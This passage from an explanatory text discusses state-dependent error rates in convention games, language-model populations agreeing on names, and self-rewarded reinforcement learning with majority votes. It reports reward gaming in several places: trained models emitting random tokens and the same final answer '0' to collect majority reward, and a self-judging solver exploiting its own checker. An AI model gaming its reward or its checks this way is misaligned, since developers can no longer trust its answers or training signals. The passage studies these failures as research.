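The counts so far assume that everyone errs equally often, whatever the group is doing. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that this assumption produces the result. They argue that if errors represent experiments, players will surely experiment less when they are earning a lot or are very experienced.

In their example, two players score 8 each if both choose option 1 and 6 each if both choose option 2. If they differ, the one who chose option 1 gets nothing and the other gets 4. Option 2 is risk-dominant, so equal error rates favour it. Suppose instead that players err at rate ε near the convention of choosing option 2, and at the lower rate ε^α near the convention of choosing option 1. In a large group, errors then favour option 1 once α exceeds 3/2. For example, if players err once in every 100 choices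 near the option 2 convention, they must err less than once in every 1,000 near the option 1 convention.

A fixed ratio between the two error rates would not be enough. If players erred half as often under the better convention, leaving it would still become increasingly likely relative to leaving the worse one as both rates fell towards zero. But a fixed ratio can matter in an actual system, where error rates do not shrink to zero. In the twelve-player game with A and B, where leaving A takes only three errors, the two conventions would be about equally durable if players erred in 5 per cent of rounds under B and about once in 8,000 rounds under A.

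Bergin and Lipman prove the much more general result that, for any long-run outcome possible without errors, some set of small error rates will keep the group close to it. They don't claim to know which rates are realistic. They argue that a prediction needs a reason for its error rates, and that "players sometimes experiment" is not a sufficient one.

For artificial learners, the reason for errors is in the code, and different exploration rules can favour different conventions. AlphaZero mixes the same share of noise into its network's move probabilities, whatever they are. The Boltzmann rule from the climbing game makes errors rarer when they lose more points. In the first game, choosing wrongly loses 1 point when everyone else follows A and 3 points when everyone else follows B. At a temperature of 1, players would err 27 per cent of the time under A and only 5 per cent under B, which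 makes B, the worse convention, even more secure. A rule that reduced exploration as scores rose would instead favour A, since scores are higher under A.

Weidenholzer also describes Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi's reply to the objection, which relies on local interaction. On the circle, two errors are enough to start the risk-dominant convention, however many players there are, while the number of errors needed to remove it grows with the circle. On a large enough circle, that convention is therefore the harder one to leave, even if players err much more often under it. This preserves the theory's prediction but gives no reason for optimism, because in the first game the convention that is harder to leave on large circles is the worse one.

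Another objection, from Kim and Wong, concerns which errors are possible. In one of the games that Weidenholzer discusses, A is the safe option and B the better one:

| Your choice | Other player: A | Other player: B | Other player: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | −2W |
| **B** | 0 | 4 | −W |
| **C** | −3W | −3W | −3W |

C does worse than A and B against every opponent if W is positive, so no sensible player would choose it. Without C, errors favour A. But suppose W is 40, all twelve players follow A, and one of them picks C by mistake. The other eleven now average −4.5 with A and would average −3.6 with B, so a single error is enough to move them to B, the better convention. The payoffs are contrived, and Weidenholzer also found that adding such an option does not have this effect in a large enough circle. Still, in a group where everyone meets everyone, the outcome can depend on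 whether the random choices include options that no competent player would use.

### Language models that choose names

The players in these models follow simple rules set by economists. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with large language models, programs trained on text to predict the next word. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all from 2023 and 2024. Each group consisted of copies of a single model.

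At each step the researchers drew two agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw a record of its last five games, with both players' choices and its own score. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points and did not mention a wider group. They shuffled the list every time so that agents couldn't coordinate by picking the first letter.

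The models' weights stayed fixed, so this was not self-play training. Agents adapted only by responding to the record they were shown, much as Young's players respond to a sample of past games. The randomness came from the language models drawing each word from a probability distribution.

Groups of 24 agreed on a single letter by round 15, counted across the population, with three of the models, and took longer with the oldest model, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 reached consensus in a similar number of rounds, and groups with 26 letters to choose from also reached consensus. New conventions can therefore form quickly even in large groups. The long waits in the theory apply to replacing a convention that everyone already follows.

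All the letters earned the same reward, so no consensus was worse than another. Yet each model's groups favoured certain letters over many runs, whereas chance alone should have made each letter win about equally often. With the whole alphabet available, groups settled on A because individual agents already preferred it. But with a list of ten letters that left out A, Ashery and colleagues found no significant preference in the first choices of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 2, and groups of these models still favoured some letters over others.

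The researchers limited the choice of names to Q and M and followed Llama 3.1 through its early games. With no record of earlier games, it chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. In the second game, it nearly always kept a name that had worked and switched after a failure, and M's share was 48.7 per cent. In the third game, M's share rose to 56.3 per cent.

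The difference came from how the model responded to mixed records. An agent that had played M against Q, then switched and played Q against M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters exchanged, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. This asymmetry gave M a few more successes, which later agents saw in their records. An initial preference too small for the test to detect could also have contributed, but it can't explain the unequal response to mirror-image records.

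So separate runs can agree on a letter that has no advantage, because the copies share a bias. More runs with the same model would only repeat that bias, unlike in the earlier sections, where disagreement between runs showed the influence of chance.

### Committed minorities

Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn a consensus. They filled every agent's record with successful games on one of the two letters, then added agents that always played the other letter. These committed agents have the same effect as many simultaneous errors, but don't depend on chance. On the resurfaced road, four drivers out of twelve who always kept right would be enough to make the rest switch to the right.

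Since both letters earned the same reward, a player who responded only to the current mix in the group would switch once more than half of the others used the new letter. The threshold can be lower when agents respond to a few remembered games, because an agent sometimes meets several committed players in a short time. Ashery and colleagues cite theoretical estimates of 10 to 40 per cent of the group, and an experiment with people supported a threshold of 25 per cent.

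The language models varied far more. In one case with Llama 3, a minority of 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, was enough to dislodge the established letter. In one case with Llama 2, it took 67 per cent. Within each model, the letter that groups tended to choose when starting from nothing was also harder to dislodge. The measurements are not fully comparable between models, because the Llama 3 groups were twice as large as the others and their agents remembered three games instead of five.

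Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents, so random choice did undo an established consensus. But both letters had the same payoff, so the model's bias must have determined the direction of the switch.

Ashery and colleagues trace the difference to how often agents depart from each convention. Near the convention for the stronger letter, agents soon have records that make them almost certain to repeat it, while near the weaker one they keep trying the alternative. The error rate therefore depends on the current convention, a possibility Bergin and Lipman raised, although higher earnings play no part in it here. Ashery and colleagues suggest studying unequal payoffs next. Such an experiment could set a model's bias against the better-paying letter and show which the group follows.

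## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

The groups of language models in the previous section agreed on a letter without any training. Developers also train language models on the models' own answers, and some methods reward an answer simply for matching the model's other answers. This is the extreme case from the first section, where no outside score can show that the agreement is wrong.

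### A checker and a majority vote

Because a language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, it may reach several different answers if it tries the same maths question sixteen times. In reinforcement learning with a checker, a program compares each final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes responses with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. In the standard rule that Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe, the size of the adjustment depends on the response's advantage:

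advantage = reward − average reward for the question

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for known solutions. Its method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, samples 64 responses to a question and treats the most common final answer as correct, even if fewer than half of the responses give it. Each response with that answer gets a reward of 1, and the model trains on 32 of the 64 responses.

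Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 55 per cent of the time, the right answer 30 per cent and another wrong answer 15 per cent. If a checker rewards right answers, the average reward is 0.30, so a right response has an advantage of 0.70 and a wrong one −0.30. If a majority vote decides the reward, the more common wrong answer normally wins. Responses that give it then have an advantage of 0.45, and all others, including the right ones, have −0.55.

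We can treat each answer as a single choice with its own adjustable score and a probability proportional to e raised to that score. Each training step changes the score by the answer's probability times its advantage. The table shows the result after five steps.

| Answer | Start | With a checker | With a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 55% | 18% | 85% |
| Right answer | 30% | 74% | 9% |
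| Other wrong answer | 15% | 8% | 6% |

Chance can still change the result of a vote. The right answer gets more votes than the common wrong one in about 10% of 16-sample groups, but in only about 1% of 64-sample groups, so taking more samples makes the wrong result more likely. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates errors due to small samples from errors that occur because the model's most likely answer is wrong. Developers can reduce the first kind, but they generally can't detect the second without outside information.

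Sampling more randomly doesn't help either. A higher temperature brings the three probabilities closer together, but in this simplified model their order stays the same. In a real model the temperature acts on every token, so raising it could change which final answer is most common, but it doesn't tend to favour the right one.

The model already tries the right answer about five times in sixteen, so the answer to the first of the three questions is clearly yes. The answer to the second is no, because the vote rewards the right answer less than the model's usual one. Real models often fail in this way too. *TRUER* (2026) compared how often 32 responses included a correct answer with how often the vote selected one, and found many questions where at least one response was correct but the vote chose a wrong answer.

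### Rare answers with a checker

Even a perfect checker can only reward an answer that the model produces. A correct answer with a probability of 0.001 appears in about 1.6 per cent of groups of sixteen samples. If the other answers are all wrong, every response in the remaining groups gets a reward of 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model would need about 700 samples for an even chance of producing the correct answer at least once.

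Groups without any signal are common in practice. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 256 maths questions. For 92 of the questions, a checker gave every response the same reward. Presumably the model answered some of those questions correctly every time.

When a rare answer does appear, its probability grows slowly. If its probability is p, its score rises by about p at each step, because the model rarely samples it. A given rise in score also adds less to a small probability than to a large one, so the probability grows by roughly p² per step. The time the answer needs to become common is therefore roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, and about half of that time passes before the probability first doubles.

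By this rule, an answer that starts with probability 0.001 takes about fifty times as long to become common as one that starts at 0.05, which is roughly the probability that AlphaZero's untrained network gives each first move. Many current methods speed this up by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single success among sixteen responses then counts about four times as much, but the model still has to produce that success first.

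A pretrained language model gets its preferences from its training text, so a correct answer may be rare before reinforcement learning begins. But those preferences also make that training possible, because a model that chose every token with equal probability would almost never write a coherent solution for the checker to reward.

### Early gains and later collapse

Majority reward often works well at first. Zuo and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. After training, a single response was correct more often than the original model's majority vote had been, so the model had done more than learn to repeat its original majority answers.

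Zuo and colleagues point out that most responses can get the correct reward even when the vote picks the wrong answer. At the start of training on AIME, the vote was right on only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers were so varied that most of them differed from the most common answer and correctly received no reward. In the example above, where 55 per cent of responses give the same wrong answer, only the 15 per cent that give the other wrong answer would get the correct reward. Majority reward is therefore most harmful when a model makes the same mistake consistently.

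Shafayat and colleagues compared training with majority reward to training with a checker, using the same model and three sets of maths problems. On two of the sets, majority reward matched the checker's best results on separate test questions. On the third, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy with majority reward at first rose about as fast as with the checker. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75 per cent of the checker's final level, then collapsed, while the model trained with the checker kept improving gradually.

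During the collapse, the majority reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write a string of almost random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer, whatever the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another Qwen model after 846 training steps. That model calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel, and both responses earned the full reward.

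This universal answer needn't have been common at the start, because rewarding agreement can create a new convention well into training. Once every response agrees, no alternative can earn a higher reward. The random tokens also show that a model can vary its text a lot without exploring different answers.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the collapse by tuning settings such as the sampling temperature and the number of responses. Even with the most stable combination, a small Qwen model collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How long a model trains before collapsing also depends on what it learned beforehand. One Qwen model's rewards were almost all wrong by step 200, while more than 80 per cent stayed correct for a version further trained on worked solutions.

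Collapse also depends on the number of questions. In runs of 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 questions, but a collapse every time with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon settles on an answer to each question. All its responses then agree, every advantage falls to zero and training effectively stops. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers differ, until it settles on one answer that it gives to every question. If so, the small sets are stable because the model has stopped learning, which would preserve wrong answers as well as right ones.

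### How early votes settle a question

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this settling in about 13,000 runs, each of which trained a model on one multiple-choice question with ten options. They counted a question as decided when one option reached a probability of 95 per cent. Separately, they trained on sets of questions for 300 steps, and the answer did not change for any of the 1,792 questions after they were decided.

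Once the model has settled on one answer to a question, an alternative with the remaining 5 per cent probability would win a vote among eight responses in only about one group in 5,000. A checker would reward that alternative whenever it appeared, which would happen in about one group in three.

Chance has the most influence at the start, when two answers are nearly level. In one simulated example with eight responses per step, the answer that started slightly behind won 30 per cent of the runs. The lead that luck can overturn is roughly proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a quarter halves that lead. Majority training usually settles on the answer that started ahead, but when the initial gap is small, different runs reach different final answers to the same question.

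Hwang and colleagues used single-letter answers and no extra reward for exploration, so their runs don't show whether such a reward could undo a choice after the model has converged on an answer. The runs show that which answer wins depends on more than the starting probabilities. The options share the network's parameters, so raising the score of one can help one close rival more than another. When they included this effect, their predictions of the winners, made before training, were more accurate than those of a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards.

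Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual maths problems with full written solutions. Across three models and two sets of problems, they classed 0.7 per cent of problems as newly learned and 21.6 per cent as degraded. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 53.8 per cent degraded for a small Llama model but only 0.8 per cent for the stronger Qwen3-4B.

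Training can also overturn a majority that was correct at first. On the problems that the Llama model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer initially won about 58 per cent of the votes, but almost none by the final third of training. He and colleagues prove that training converges on the initial majority answer, but they assume that the winner of the vote never changes, which was evidently untrue here. These losses did not show in the Llama model's average accuracy on MATH-500, which rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent because the model became more reliable on other problems.

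### How training on other questions can help

The strongest evidence against simple lock-in comes from Wilson and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions, once rewarding answers that a checker marked correct and once rewarding answers that matched the model's majority answer. Each step combined the responses to 256 questions into one update. They estimate that at practical batch sizes, a question's own responses cause less than 1 per cent of the change in how the model answers it, and the responses to other questions cause the rest.

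In the first batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them. The wrong votes pushed the network in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the correct votes pushed it in a common direction.

Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting a checker's rewards. Reversing 30 per cent of them at random weakened the update but left its average direction unchanged. When they instead reversed a similar share by a fixed rule, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction. An error shared by many questions is therefore much more harmful than many unrelated errors.

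The effect carried over to problems outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of majority training, it was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as fresh sampling alone would change. He and colleagues found a similar effect on a very small scale when they rewarded a model for confidence on six problems, one at a time. The highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong on those problems, but the model's answers to two unrelated problems went from wrong to right.

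These results are compatible with the lock-in that Hwang and colleagues observed. Their runs used the same question at every step, while Wilson and colleagues used large batches of varied questions and stopped after 20 steps. Wilson and colleagues also expect trouble when training revisits the same questions until errors accumulate. The checker still did better than majority reward on MATH-500, where the share of problems with a correct majority rose from 74.7 per cent to 84.5 with the checker and to 77.2 with majority reward.

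A model can abandon a wrong consensus on one question because it learns something from other questions that changes which answer it prefers, not because it gives more random answers to that question. This is why the simplified calculation with three separate answers is too pessimistic for a model in its first few steps on varied material.

### Falling entropy and the original model's range

Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's choices even when the reward is correct. In the worked example, the entropy of the three answers starts at 1.4 bits and falls after five steps to 1.1 with the checker and 0.8 with majority reward. Researchers call it entropy collapse when a model's entropy falls very low during training. According to *PEAR* (2025), Cui and colleagues showed in 2025 that reinforcing responses that are already likely and earn above-average rewards systematically lowers entropy.

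This loss of entropy may be harmless on questions the model has solved, but it could spread to questions where the model still needs to explore. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy also fell, though more slowly, on kinds of questions that were not in the training data. The confidence of models that lost more entropy also matched their accuracy less closely.

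*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that rare solutions tend to appear where entropy is high, and its remedy is to give responses extra credit for high entropy. But entropy can also be high without useful exploration, as it was when the collapsed model produced random tokens. Zuo and colleagues found that sampling at a temperature of 1.0 instead of 0.6 encouraged exploration on difficult questions, but entropy also stayed high throughout training in their failed runs.

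Researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained with a checker produced solutions already within the original model's range, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. Copying solutions from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning. The ProRL project took the opposite side and argued for much longer training. The dispute was still open in 2026, when the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claimed that well-ordered training material could take a model "beyond the base model".

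Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as outside a model's range. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in practice researchers check whether a solution appears within a fixed number of samples. A solution with probability 0.001 appears in a set of 256 samples only about 23 per cent of the time. If training raises that probability to 0.1, the change will look like a new ability in some tests and better use of an existing one in others.

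Once a model has reached an early consensus, it makes little practical difference whether another solution has a probability of zero or one in a billion, because a solution that never appears during training can't earn a reward. Easier related questions might still make such a solution more likely, as they seem to have done for the 13 repaired test problems.

### Rewards for minority and novel answers

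Some methods keep the vote but try to stop it from eliminating the alternatives too early. Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the winner for that question keeps changing. They also reduce the reward while the vote is unstable, and skip some updates on questions where one answer dominates after a period of competition.

Across four sets of maths problems, this raised the average accuracy of majority training from 24.1 to 29.2 per cent for the Llama model, from 42.3 to 45.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6 to 59.7 for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's share of degraded problems fell from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. But in the worked example, where the right answer has 30 per cent, the protection might never activate, because the common wrong answer wins nearly every vote of 64 and the winner hardly changes. An answer with a probability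 of 0.001 would also fall far short of a quarter of the votes.

*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) describes EVOL-RL, a method that combines selection by majority with a reward for novelty. The researchers trained models on three sets of maths problems and tracked how often the majority answer among 16 responses was correct on the 2025 AIME questions. This figure rose early and then levelled off with the ordinary majority reward, but kept rising and settled at a higher level when the novelty reward was added.

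Preserving variety can improve later votes because the model has more alternatives when it learns something useful from another question. But novelty is not evidence that an answer is right, so if the model is rewarded for new ways of reaching the common wrong answer, the vote remains wrong.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular false answer gains votes from one round to the next, and shows a case in which checking the responses with an outside tool corrected the vote. Such a check restores a reward that doesn't depend on which answers the model already tends to give, at least for questions the tool can test.

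### Models that write their own problems

Self-play for language models usually means that a model both sets problems and solves them, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it. The two roles can belong to one model or to separate ones. A steady supply of new problems could keep the system from endlessly repeating a few questions, but whether it corrects a shared mistake depends on how the system scores the solutions.

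He and colleagues describe several such systems. In R-Zero, the solver learns from a majority vote, and the model that writes the problems gets the highest reward when the solver's confidence is close to 50 per cent. This is meant to produce problems that are neither too easy nor too hard, and a penalty for repetition encourages variety. But the reward doesn't distinguish a solver that is right half the time from one that gives the same wrong answer half the time. The question in the worked example, with 55 per cent for a wrong answer, would be nearly ideal by this measure.

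Absolute Zero has a model write programming tasks and runs code to obtain and check the solutions. Both copies of a model could label a faulty program correct, but running it would produce the wrong output. A rare correct solution therefore earns its reward even if every other response differs, provided the model produces it.

A model can also check its own answers if checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target. Finding the right combination takes some search, but checking one takes only arithmetic. They trained two Qwen models on 4,000 puzzles, with each model judging its own solutions. Around training step 200, the judgements became less accurate as the solver learned to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved correctly kept rising.

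The recovery depended on the starting model and the wording of the prompt. A version of the smaller model trained to follow instructions improved with both checking prompts that He and colleagues tried, while the version without that training improved with only one.
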